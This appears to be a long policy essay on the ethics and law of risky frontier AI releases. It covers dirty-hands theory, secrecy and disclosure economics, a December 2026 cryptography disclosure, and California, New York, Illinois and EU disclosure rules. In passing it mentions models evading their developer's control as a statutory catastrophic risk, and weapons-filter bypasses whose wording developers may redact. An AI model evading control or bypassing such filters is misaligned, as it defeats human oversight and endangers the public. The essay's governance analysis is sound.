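The main objection to dirty hands is that the idea makes no sense. If the politician was right to order the torture, ordering it was not wrong. The philosopher Kai Nielsen calls the category "a conceptual confusion". He thinks that someone who faces two evils should choose the lesser, and does no wrong by choosing it, even if they feel guilty about it.

Walzer agrees that feeling guilty is not the same as being guilty, and illustrates this with a firing squad. Some squads load a few rifles with blanks, so that nobody knows whether he fired a fatal shot. If the execution is just, the trick spares innocent men a painful feeling, and we should be glad when it works. But one man might believe the prisoner is innocent and still take part for some overriding reason. If the blanks comfort him, he cannot have held that belief very seriously. His guilt rests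 on a judgment about what he has done, and uncertainty about his own rifle does not change that judgment.

This shows that guilt can be more than a reflex, but not that the man's judgment is correct. Nielsen could reply that if the reason for taking part was good enough, the man is mistaken about his guilt. Some utilitarians, who judge acts by their consequences, would still want him to feel guilty, because guilt makes people slower to break useful rules. Walzer answers that the more fully people accept this account, the less likely they are to feel guilty, so the account stops being useful once politicians believe it.

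The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several ways to resolve the contradiction. One is to say that morality is not the only source of reasons, and that "necessity" sometimes overrules it. The torture is then morally wrong but right by some other standard. Coady thinks this may make the view consistent without making it true, since many people deny that anything can overrule morality. Another way, which Walzer leans towards, is to place the conflict inside morality, for instance between respect for rights and concern for consequences. Walzer also appeals to the special duties of political leaders, but Coady objects that a role creates real duties only if ordinary morality supports the role, so a Mafia killer cannot justify his killings by citing the requirements of his job.

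Michael Stocker's reply seems to me the most promising to develop, but it needs a distinction that ordinary speech blurs.

He holds that some moral evaluations do not guide action. "You should order it" is about what to do, while "you wronged him" is about what one person has done to another, and both can be true of the same act. A critic can still deny that the prisoner, or the public exposed to a risky model, was wronged, but logic alone cannot establish this, so the critic has to argue about the case.

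The practical disagreement is also smaller than it looks. As Coady notes, the philosopher W.D. Ross thought that someone who rightly sets aside a duty need not feel shame, but may feel "compunction" and may have to make up for it. So a developer that rejects the idea of dirty hands may still owe people an explanation and some repair, but it can reject the demand to admit a wrong and accept a penalty for it.

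### What the developer would have to do

The developer would first have to admit that it put people in danger without their consent, and that those people have a complaint against it. Rating the risk "low" does not amount to that admission. Writing about a politician's dirty hands, Walzer says that someone who was only a politician would "pretend that they were clean".

The developer would have to explain the decision to the people it exposed to the risk, including which alternatives it rejected. It would still owe them this explanation if the release turned out well. Walzer rejects the view that success wipes out the guilt, writing that "history has no powers of absolution", partly because outcomes have many causes. If a model causes no disaster, the developer may have judged the risk well or just been lucky.

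The penalty is the most disputed demand. Walzer rejects the view he finds in the sociologist Max Weber, that a leader's private suffering is enough, because such a leader "himself fixes the price he pays". He prefers the view in Albert Camus's play about Russian assassins who accept execution for their killings. Walzer compares them to people who break a law for moral reasons and accept the punishment. He admits that there is usually nobody to punish a politician with dirty hands. Courts and regulators could punish a company, however.

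According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Neil Levy and Tamar Meisels think it unfair to punish people for doing what they had to do. Walzer's best answer is that leaders can never be certain they have found the best way to their goal, and the public does not want them to break moral rules too quickly or too often. A developer that expects to be penalised for a risky release has a reason to check its case again, but also a reason to keep quiet. If only companies that confess are penalised, companies do better by hiding what they did, so a penalty works only if outsiders can discover the facts without a confession.

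A duty to repair the harm is easier to defend. Walzer cites Robert Nozick's suggestion that breaking a rule for good reasons may leave a "duty to make reparations". Stephen de Wijze argues that democratic citizens should share the cost of compensating the victims of their leaders' decisions, perhaps through taxes. When the decision-maker is a company, its shareholders should pay first, since they stood to gain. But compensation is impossible after a catastrophe that kills everyone. For risks of that size, the developer would have to act in advance, for example by spending part of its profits on defences against the dangers it creates.

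The developer would also have to try to change the situation that forced the choice. Coady argues that leaders who plead necessity without making such efforts should not convince anyone. He gives the example of a politician who inherits an unjust war and continues it briefly to end it well. That politician should afterwards change the policies that led to the war. The equivalent for a developer is to work for rules or agreements that would make the next risky release unnecessary.

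All of this depends on other people being able to find out what happened. They cannot judge an explanation without evidence of the alternatives, and an injured person cannot claim compensation without tracing the injury to the model. If a developer uses a model only internally, the people at risk may not know that it exists.

### Can a private company have dirty hands?

Walzer wrote about politicians because they claim to act in the public's name, rule over people, and use force. Fifty years later, he still presented dirty hands as a problem for politicians. Elected officials have public authority to make dangerous decisions, and voters can remove them afterwards. A frontier developer has no such authority and makes money from the release, and the public cannot vote out its chief executive.

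The profit alone does not settle the question, since Walzer says that politicians also serve themselves when success brings them power and glory. Coady doubts that voters give their leaders permission to violate deep moral rules, just as hiring a debt collector does not give the collector permission to torture debtors. If voters give no such permission, a developer's customers and investors have certainly not authorised it to endanger other people.

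One reply is that people outside government are sometimes responsible for others' safety too. In the Tarasoff case, a counsellor at the University of California at Berkeley learned that a client planned to kill a former girlfriend. The counsellor broke confidentiality and told the police, who investigated but took no further action, and the client killed her. A court later held that the counsellor should have warned her or her family. Walzer himself allows that people can get dirty hands in private life. Williams thinks that business involves many of the same distasteful acts as politics, but that people blame politicians more because politicians claim a higher purpose. A company that says it builds dangerous technology for humanity's benefit also claims a higher purpose, so it can expect to be judged as politicians are.

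However, the Tarasoff case supports only part of a developer's defence. The counsellor's position created a duty to protect someone but gave no permission to endanger other people. Responsibility for others' safety can therefore increase what a company owes without authorising it to take risks on their behalf.

A developer might instead compare itself to an aid agency. Jennifer Rubenstein has studied aid agencies in refugee camps where armed groups exploited the agencies' food and medicine. The agencies could either abandon people in need or stay and help to prolong the violence. Rubenstein says they had "spattered hands", because they unintentionally contributed to harm done by others. The comparison partly fits a developer whose customers misuse its model. It fits less well when the model itself does the damage, or when the developer helped to create the race that it says leaves it no choice.

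The company's lack of public authority therefore counts against the claim that the release was right in the first place. If the company had no right to make the decision, it simply did wrong, without the justification that dirty hands in Walzer's sense require. It then owes the public at least as much as it would if the release had been justified.

### Does Anthropic's constitution meet these demands?

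Anthropic comes close to the language of dirty hands in its constitution for Claude, which describes the character and values it wants its models to have and is used to train them. Anthropic writes that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably develop advanced AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. It restates its bet on taking part, and says that competition, limited time and immature science shape its efforts to do right by Claude and the rest of the world. It adds, "We take full responsibility for our actions regardless."

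This is more candid than claiming that everything is fine. It combines a justification (the bet) with something like an excuse (the poor conditions). But a company can admit that conditions are bad without admitting that it has wronged anybody. The explanation also covers only the general decision to build frontier AI, so a reader could accept it and still not know whether a particular release was justified. Elsewhere in the constitution, Anthropic calls commercial success "central to our mission", so the commercial pressure it regrets is also part of its plan.

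The passage does contain an apology to Claude. If Claude's interests matter morally and it is bearing costs because of these conditions, then "to whatever extent we are contributing unnecessarily to those costs, we apologize." The word "unnecessarily" limits the apology to the kind anyone should make after an ordinary mistake. It leaves out the harm that dirty hands is about, since Walzer's politician has to answer for harm he thought was necessary.

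Anthropic also offers Claude something closer to repair. It has committed to preserving the weights of models it has deployed or used significantly, with rare exceptions, and to interviewing models about their preferences before retiring them. In the passage, Anthropic offers the public no comparable measures. It takes "full responsibility" without specifying a penalty or anyone who could impose one.

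Claude's constitution is written largely for Claude, so it would be unfair to expect it to account for every release. Anthropic's risk reports are a better place for that, and its scaling policy already requires it to publish some of its reasoning when it relies on what competitors are doing. The constitution's apology appears in the section on Claude's wellbeing. Joe Carlsmith, who wrote significant parts of that section, thinks no private company should be in a position to impose such risks. The public faces those risks too, and Anthropic owes it an equally direct statement of what it was exposed to, why, and what the company will do if the bet goes wrong.

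## What can outsiders accept or infer when the evidence is withheld?

A developer that owes the public an explanation for a risky release may say that part of the explanation is too dangerous to publish. Outsiders then have to decide whether to accept the secrecy and what to infer from it. Political theorists have long argued about when people should accept secrecy, mostly by governments. Economists have studied what buyers can infer when a seller withholds information about its product.

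### Openness about the secret

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the basic dilemma in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999). Citizens can hold officials to account only if they know what the officials are doing, but some policies stop working once people know about them. Mokrosinska (2022), in *Necessary but Illegitimate*, gives the example of police who want to infiltrate a criminal network. Their plan would fail if they announced where they will place their undercover agents, but nobody can hold them to account for a plan they keep secret.

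AI safeguards raise the same dilemma, since evidence of how well a weapons filter works can also show attackers how to get past it.

Thompson's answer is second-order publicity, in which the content stays hidden but the public knows that there is a secret and can argue about whether to allow it. For an AI release, the developer would have to disclose what kind of evidence it is withholding, why, for how long, and who outside the company checks it.

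Thompson and Amy Gutmann turned this idea into a test for governments. Officials may keep the details of a policy secret if they disclose the policy itself and admit that they are withholding the details. Citizens decide in advance whether the policy is justified and review the details afterwards. A government that wanted secret prisons would need public approval to have them, though it could stay silent about any particular prison.

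A risk report with visible redactions passes part of this test because readers know that something is missing. Anthropic's "Model 2" would have failed it before August 2026 because the public did not know the model existed.

### Needing a secret does not make it legitimate

Governments usually defend secrecy as necessary for the country's survival or for getting things done. Mokrosinska accepts that secrecy is sometimes necessary but denies that this makes it democratically legitimate, because citizens cannot authorise what they don't know about. Secrecy also prevents debate about whether a claimed emergency is real and how much secrecy it requires. For example, the surveillance programme that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013 rested on judgments about how much risk to accept in exchange for privacy, and reasonable people disagree about such judgments.

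She concludes that officials who keep a necessary secret may act beyond their authority and still be vindicated. This resembles Walzer's view of dirty hands.

The Manhattan Project illustrates the difference between needing secrecy and having the authority to impose it. Congress voted most of the roughly two billion dollars for the project without knowing what the money was for. Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war spending, dropped his questions about the project in 1943 at the request of the secretary of war, and learned the details only after becoming president in 1945. The secrecy was probably necessary while the Allies feared a German bomb, but on Mokrosinska's view, that need could not replace permission from Congress and the voters, who had never granted it. By the end of 1944 Allied investigators had evidence that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the public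 could not ask whether the project should continue because it did not know the project existed.

Thompson replies that citizens might well consent to such secrets if they had the chance. This is plausible for undercover policing, which almost everyone wants to succeed, but much less plausible for a risky AI release, where people disagree about the risk itself.

### Who checks the person keeping the secret?

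Second-order publicity is useful only if someone can tell whether the stated reasons are true. Sagar explains in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* that this is hard because nobody can judge the harm from revealing a secret without knowing it. Democracies therefore leave that judgment to the executive, the body they want to check. Sagar compares this to asking a suspect to provide the evidence.

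Giving reasons can also reveal part of the secret. For decades US officials refused requests for even general figures on intelligence spending. William Colby, a former head of the CIA, argued that publishing a single figure would start a debate about why it had gone up or down, which would soon reveal the details.

Officials can also defend a policy with evidence they refuse to show. Attorney General Alberto Gonzales said that warrantless surveillance had helped protect America from terrorist attacks, but that he could not give examples because the programme was classified. Sagar thinks citizens cannot simply dismiss such claims, since they allowed state secrecy on the grounds that some information has to stay secret. Citizens need either access to the evidence or confidence that officials withheld it fairly. Readers of a risk report are in the same position when a developer cites tests it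 will not publish.

Courts and legislators can examine secrets on the public's behalf, but they depend on the executive for access because it runs the security agencies. The public also can't watch the overseers at work, so it can't tell a committee that missed an abuse, or agreed to overlook it, from one that correctly found nothing wrong.

Sagar argues that democracies therefore rely heavily on leaks, and that oversight then depends on private institutions and the character of individuals. A leaker may have a grudge or may have seen only part of the evidence, and readers can't compare the leak with the rest of the evidence. The November 2026 Axios report about worried staff at Anthropic and OpenAI had this weakness.

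### How far do these arguments apply to companies?

Sagar and Mokrosinska write about states, and their arguments only partly apply to companies. In *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy*, Mokrosinska (2018) describes the right to know as one that people hold against their government. A company can reply that its test results never belonged to the public and that trade secrets need no democratic approval. That is a good reply when the secret is a soft drink recipe, but a poor one when it is evidence of a danger to people who have never dealt with the company.

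In other ways, a company has a weaker case than a government. It lacks public authority, and a country's survival is a stronger reason for secrecy than a company's survival.

The argument that secrecy helps people get things done applies better to AI developers. Mokrosinska cites research suggesting that closed meetings make compromise easier and improve debate, and the British government used similar reasoning to withhold Cabinet minutes from March 2003 about the war in Iraq. A developer's safety staff may also argue more frankly in private. This justifies hiding who argued for what, but not which options the company rejected or the fact that its staff disagreed.

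Companies also face different checks from governments. The public cannot file freedom of information requests with them, and no law sets a date for declassifying their files. But a government can order a company to hand over evidence, and if it does, the evidence can be checked independently.

Legislators could also decide which secrets a company may keep. Mokrosinska argues that when a democracy passes a freedom of information law, it decides what people may know and therefore what officials may withhold. California's frontier AI law similarly allows developers to make certain redactions, which they must explain. Secrecy is better justified when a law permits it than when a company merely claims it is necessary.

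### Why silence can be bad news

Outsiders may also be able to infer something from silence. Two 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, showed that sellers may reveal the quality of their products even if no law requires it, a result economists call unravelling.

Suppose AI models come in five safety levels, from 1 (the most dangerous) to 5 (the safest), and all five are equally likely. Each developer knows its model's level, can prove it for free, and wants outsiders to believe the level is as high as possible. Outsiders know all this.

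If every developer kept quiet, outsiders would assume each was at the average level, which is 3. Developers at level 5 would then gain by publishing their proof. Once they do, the average of those still silent is 2.5, so developers at level 4 gain by publishing too. The average then falls to 2, so developers at level 3 publish, and then to 1.5, so those at level 2 publish. Only developers at level 1 are still silent, so outsiders can treat silence as proof of level 1.

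This result, which suggests that outsiders can learn everything without a regulator, depends on every developer being able to disclose. Suppose that half the developers at each level have a good reason not to, such as a proof that would reveal how to defeat their safeguards, and that outsiders cannot tell which ones. With 100 developers, the outcome is as follows.

| Safety level | Have a good reason for silence | Could disclose but stay silent | Disclose |
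|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 4 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The 70 silent developers have an average level of about 2.6:

(20 × 1 + 20 × 2 + 10 × 3 + 10 × 4 + 10 × 5) ÷ 70 ≈ 2.6

A developer at level 3 still gains by disclosing, since 3 is better than 2.6, but developers at levels 1 and 2 do better by keeping quiet. The economist Ronald Dye analysed this kind of partial silence in 1985, in a model of managers who may or may not have information to disclose.

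If outsiders assume that every silent developer is at level 1, they are wrong about 50 of the 70, but if they accept every excuse, they also excuse 20 developers who have no good reason for silence.

Outsiders could infer more from silence if fewer developers had good excuses for it. If only a tenth of the developers at each level had one, the average level of silent developers would fall to about 1.7, so developers at level 2 would disclose. An honest reviewer who could confirm which excuses were genuine would help even more, because silence without a confirmed excuse would again mean level 1. This is a practical argument for second-order publicity with an outside check, which lets outsiders distinguish a developer that cannot disclose from one that would rather not.

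Even a genuine excuse for withholding evidence may be a bad sign, because developers of more dangerous models probably have better reasons for secrecy. A way around the safeguards matters more when the model can do more harm. Suppose there are 20 developers at each of five levels, with level 1 the most dangerous, and that 18 have a good reason for secrecy at level 1, 14 at level 2, 10 at level 3, 6 at level 4 and 2 at level 5. The average level of these 50 developers is 2.2, compared with 3 for all 100. If a reviewer confirmed their excuses, outsiders would know that the developers had been honest about their reasons, but should still think their models more dangerous than average.

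### When silence tells outsiders less

Unravelling also fails under several other conditions, most of which are common in AI.

- **Disclosure is costly.** Publishing a test may reveal trade secrets or give evidence to people who sue. A developer with a fairly safe model may then stay silent because the gain in reputation is too small to cover the cost.
- **Nobody can verify the claim.** If proof is impossible, a developer at level 1 can announce that it is at level 5. A risk rating of "low" has this problem unless someone independent has seen the evidence for it.
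- **Outsiders do not know that there is anything to disclose.** They cannot draw conclusions from silence about a model they have never heard of.
- **The developer does not know its own level.** It may have skipped a test so that it would have no bad result to report.
- **The developer's aims are unclear.** A high score on a test of hacking ability is bad news about safety, but it may attract customers and investors, so a company may be happy to publish it.

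Readers may also be too trusting. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in a laboratory experiment, *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and could report it truthfully or stay silent. A second player then guessed the number and earned more the closer the guess was, while the first earned more the higher it was. According to the theory, only players with a 1 should ever stay silent.

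In the experiment, players with secret numbers reported high ones but often withheld lower ones. Many guessers were not suspicious enough of silence. The players with the numbers expected this, and their expectations were accurate on average, so they benefited from staying silent. Guessers did better when they received repeated feedback about their mistakes.

People who read system cards rarely get such feedback, because a result that a developer withholds at launch may never come out. Film audiences seem too trusting even though they do find out whether a film was bad. In *To Review or Not to Review?*, Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo (2012) studied films that studios released without showing them to critics first. They estimated that skipping critic screenings raised a film's US box-office revenue by 10 to 30 percent, although studios tend to skip them for weak films.

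### The cryptography secret of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI disclosing that researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods, the names of the affected algorithms and the exact dates of the discoveries.

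The companies met much of Thompson's standard. They admitted that they had a secret, described what they were withholding, and told readers that the government knew. They looked for such weaknesses mainly because early discovery gives defenders time to act, which also explains why they would keep the methods from attackers. But they did not say when the secrecy would end. Both companies plan to move their own systems to newer standards, which do not share the weaknesses, by the first half of 2027, but they did not promise to publish the methods then or at any other time.

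Anthropic's earlier conduct makes its reason more believable. In July 2026 the company found attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. It described both in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) and noted that neither affected any system in use. Publishing these low-risk findings while withholding high-risk ones is what one would expect if safety was the real reason.

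Outsiders also had confirmation from a government agency. On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms, and referred journalists to the US National Security Agency (NSA) for the reasons the details were secret. The confirmation is useful because the British agency has its own reputation to protect. But the agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and Whitehouse did not describe any British test of the attack, so the agency may have been repeating an American judgment.

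The companies' actions are also evidence. They had planned to finish moving their systems several years from now, and a company is unlikely to speed up such a large job because of a weakness it doesn't think is real. Cloudflare, which protects a large share of the world's websites, had received a briefing too. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes its chief executive, Matthew Prince, who called the matter "a big deal" but declined to give details.

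All this is good evidence that the weaknesses exist, but much poorer evidence of how serious they are. On 2 December the NSA and two other US bodies said that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that on the same day the NSA urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the newer standards. The two messages are compatible if the attack is still difficult but likely to improve. But Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge the threat, while Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged.

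### Guessing the secret from the official advice

In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) tried to work out the secret from the NSA's advice. The agency had told operators to look for certain algorithms in their systems. Its list included the common 256-bit elliptic curves, which websites use to set up secure connections, but not RSA, an older method that the agency even accepted as a temporary substitute. Valsorda concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought.

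The security developer Matthew Garrett was more cautious. In *What do we do with keys?* (2026), he points out that an algorithm left off the NSA's approved list is not necessarily insecure, because the NSA usually recommends only one from each broad family. As with the 70 silent developers, an omission with a common innocent explanation is weak evidence. Valsorda's case is stronger than one based only on the omission, because it also draws on the urgency of the advice and the substitutes the NSA accepted. Garrett, who is not a cryptographer, also found part of the list odd.

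The episode supports Sagar's point that explanations can give secrets away. Operators needed to know which systems to fix first, but more precise advice from the NSA also gave attackers a better idea of where to look. If Valsorda was right, the names of the algorithms were already hardly secret by the evening of 2 December, and only the methods were still worth protecting.

Vague advice also has drawbacks. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that the experts who could explain the problem were staying quiet. He thinks the government should brief cryptographers and let them talk. He also wants NIST, the agency responsible for civilian cryptography standards, to speak for the government instead of the NSA. The NSA breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, so it can sometimes gain from a weakness that stays secret. Its push for faster upgrades suggests it was not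 trying to preserve this weakness, but it is still not a neutral judge of how much to reveal.

### Could a developer do the same for a release?

The cryptography secret was checkable partly because an expert can test a break in an algorithm. The cryptographer Matthew Green's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains this for the July findings. The attack on HAWK ran in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so Anthropic could send the code to anyone who wanted to check that it recovered secret keys.

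A developer can prove that it has a practical attack without revealing the method. A checker creates a new pair of keys, gives the developer the public one and asks it to forge a signature. If the forgery passes verification, the attack works. Doing this in public would reveal which algorithm is weak, but a government could do it in private. An attack that is only modestly faster than earlier ones is harder to confirm, because it may still need more computing power than anyone has. Experts then have to examine the mathematics, and Green notes that even when a computer has checked a proof, a human must confirm that it proves the right thing.

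As with the forged signature, some claims about a release can be tested without publishing details that would help attackers. If a developer says that its filter blocks nearly all requests for help with weapons, an evaluator can write its own set of requests, run them, and publish only the share that got through. A low share would support the developer's estimate of the harm risked, which the third premise of a lesser-evil defence depends on. Keeping the requests secret avoids giving attackers a list to copy.

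Other parts of the defence can't be tested by running code, such as whether a release would stop a rival from launching something worse, or whether a two-month delay would have done nearly as well. An outsider can read the developer's reasoning on these questions but has to judge how sound it is, and two honest reviewers may disagree. The public would therefore learn much less from a short official verdict that this reasoning is "valid" than it did from the verdict on the cryptography.

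A developer that withholds its safety case can still prove later that it did not rewrite its reasoning. On launch day, it could publish a digital fingerprint of the full safety case, including the options it rejected. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one word would change the code. When the reasons for secrecy expire, the developer would release the file, and anyone could check that it matched the fingerprint. This would not stop the developer from writing a misleading file at the start, so someone independent would still need to read it before launch.

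The people checking the cryptography findings also had different interests. Anthropic and OpenAI are rivals, and the British and American governments each had their own systems to protect. For an AI release, by contrast, the developer usually chooses the evaluators and negotiates what they may publish, although some evaluators disclose whether the company removed anything important. A rival could in principle review the evidence, but it would learn trade secrets and might gain from delaying the launch.

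The biggest difference is whether people can protect themselves without seeing the evidence. Companies and agencies that heard about the weaknesses in December could start replacing their cryptography without knowing how the attack worked. People who hear that a developer has released a dangerous model, for reasons it cannot share, have no comparable way to protect themselves. The case for letting someone independent see the evidence before the decision is therefore stronger for a model release than it was for the cryptographic weaknesses.

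## What must developers disclose by law, and to whom?

No US state yet requires a developer to show its evidence to anyone independent before releasing a model. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026 and relies mostly on documents that developers write about themselves. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which start to apply in 2027. EU rules require much more, but most of what developers send to EU officials stays confidential. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026.

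### What California requires

California's SB 53 covers two groups of companies, according to the text in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers.

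The act deals with catastrophic risk, which has a precise meaning. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
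- it carries out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human supervision;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

A model that helped many separate criminals do modest amounts of damage would fall outside the definition.

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators and the risks of internal use. The law sets no such thresholds or safeguards of its own, so a company with lax standards can comply by describing them and keeping to them. Within 30 days of any material change to the framework, the company must publish the new version and a justification for the change.

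When a company deploys a new or substantially modified model, it must also publish a transparency report. Much of it is routine, such as the release date and the languages the model supports. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved, and the other steps they took to follow the framework. A system card can serve as the report.

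In SB 53, "deploy" means making a model available to a third party, so even extensive internal use does not count. Giving outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count either. This exception would probably cover the contractors who talked to and rated Anthropic's models while its biological-weapons filters were off.

The act separately requires a large developer to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses. The office must restrict these summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and the public cannot obtain them under the state's public records law. The public would therefore not have learned about Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 through this requirement.

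The state can also learn about risks from employees. A developer may not punish or silence staff who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act. The protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, the serious events that developers must report to the state. These employees may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the company with authority over them or the problem. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who raised the concern, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter.

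Journalists are not on the list of protected recipients, so the new protection would not cover the employees who described their fears to Axios in November 2026, though other whistleblower laws might. From 2027, the attorney general will publish anonymised information about protected reports each year, which may show whether employees are using the official route.

SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from their own models, or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. These rules give some legal weight to a published rating such as "low". However, a false statement is lawful if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. The ban may also miss an important claim in a lesser-evil defence, that a rival was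 about to release something worse, because that claim is about the rival's model.

A large developer that breaks these rules, or its own framework, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can sue to collect. For the smallest company that counts as large, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. The fine alone is unlikely to change a decision about a major launch, though several violations would cost more and a lawsuit could also damage the company's reputation.

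### What a developer may black out

Suppose a developer's transparency report includes the fact that its weapons filter failed in 3% of tests, along with the wording that got past it. SB 53 lets the developer keep that wording secret under certain conditions.

1. The developer needs a permitted ground. These are its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety, US national security, and compliance with federal or state law. In the example, public safety applies.
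2. The redaction must be necessary to protect that interest. The developer can justify removing the wording, but it would have a harder time justifying the removal of the 3% figure, which gives an attacker little help.
3. The published version must describe the character of the missing material and justify its removal. For example, the developer could write that it removed successful attack methods because other people might copy them. It may say less if a fuller description would itself reveal the secret.
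4. The developer must keep the unredacted information for five years.

A developer may not withhold information because it is embarrassing or might lead to a lawsuit. The clause comes close to second-order publicity, since readers learn that there is a secret and roughly why. But Thompson's standard also calls for a time limit and an outside check, and SB 53 provides neither. The developer decides what it is necessary to withhold, and the act has no procedure for sending the full text to the state. After five years the developer may delete the information without ever publishing it. Until then, the information could help the attorney general, who might seek it in a lawsuit.

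The word "summaries" creates a bigger gap. Developers must explain their redactions when they remove information from a document, but a developer that writes a short summary without mentioning the successful wording has arguably redacted nothing and has nothing to explain. A misleading summary would be illegal, but one that merely lacks detail might be allowed. Readers can therefore learn less from a short summary with no redactions than from a long report with many.

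### What New York and Illinois add

Governor Gavin Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 but objected that its duties were too broad and not specific enough. In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought the act into line with California's law, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

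The bill that the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January imposes almost the same duties as SB 53, with the same grounds for redaction and the same five-year rule. Companies will send their internal-use summaries to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. That office must agree to any alternative schedule, whereas in California the company only has to choose a reasonable one. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. The bill has no audit requirement or whistleblower section.

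Large developers must also file a statement listing their owners, addresses and contacts. This will help officials find the right person to question, but it doesn't cover a model's dangers. The more important difference is that New York's office can write new rules, including further requirements to report or publish safety information, so it could ask developers to explain their release decisions without a new statute. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power under SB 53.

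Illinois followed in July 2026 and became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The requirements for an ownership statement and whistleblower protection take effect on 1 January 2027, and those for a safety framework and audits on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets no separate start date for the transparency report. The report is probably due from 2027, but some of its contents depend on the safety framework, which developers don't have to publish until 2028.

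From 2028 a large developer must hire an auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, though the developer may insist that the auditor read them on the premises and take no notes. The auditor then reports on whether the developer substantially complied, where it deviated and why, and how good its internal controls are.

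Because the audit also covers the redaction clause, the auditor can check whether the company had proper grounds for its redactions. SB 53 has no such outside check, although this one may come many months after a launch. The company has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report. The state also gets the redacted copy, so a private auditor paid by the company will see evidence that the attorney general does not.

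The audit also has a narrow purpose. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes it as a check on whether companies comply with their own standards. An auditor could find that a company followed its framework without judging whether the framework allowed too much risk.

### What developers must tell the EU

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A company can meet these duties by signing the voluntary Code of Practice, whose safety chapter is available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The experts who led the chapter's drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

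A signatory must send a model report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, by the time it puts a model on the market. The report has to give three kinds of reasons for going ahead:

- a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margin the company allowed for error;
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold;
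- an account of how the company made the decision, including whether outsiders influenced it and how it used the findings of independent evaluators.

The company must support this reasoning with all test results relevant to the risks, an explanation of how it ran and scored the tests, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The samples let officials see, for instance, whether a model failed a task because it lacked the ability or because it refused. The company must also describe the limits of its safeguards and compare the risk with and without them. If an event undermines the justification, the company must update the report.

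The AI Office receives all this without redactions unless national security law requires them. The company may send the full report up to 15 business days late if the office thinks the company is acting in good faith and the company promptly sends its reasons for proceeding. So officials get the company's reasoning around the time of the launch, but not necessarily early enough to study it first.

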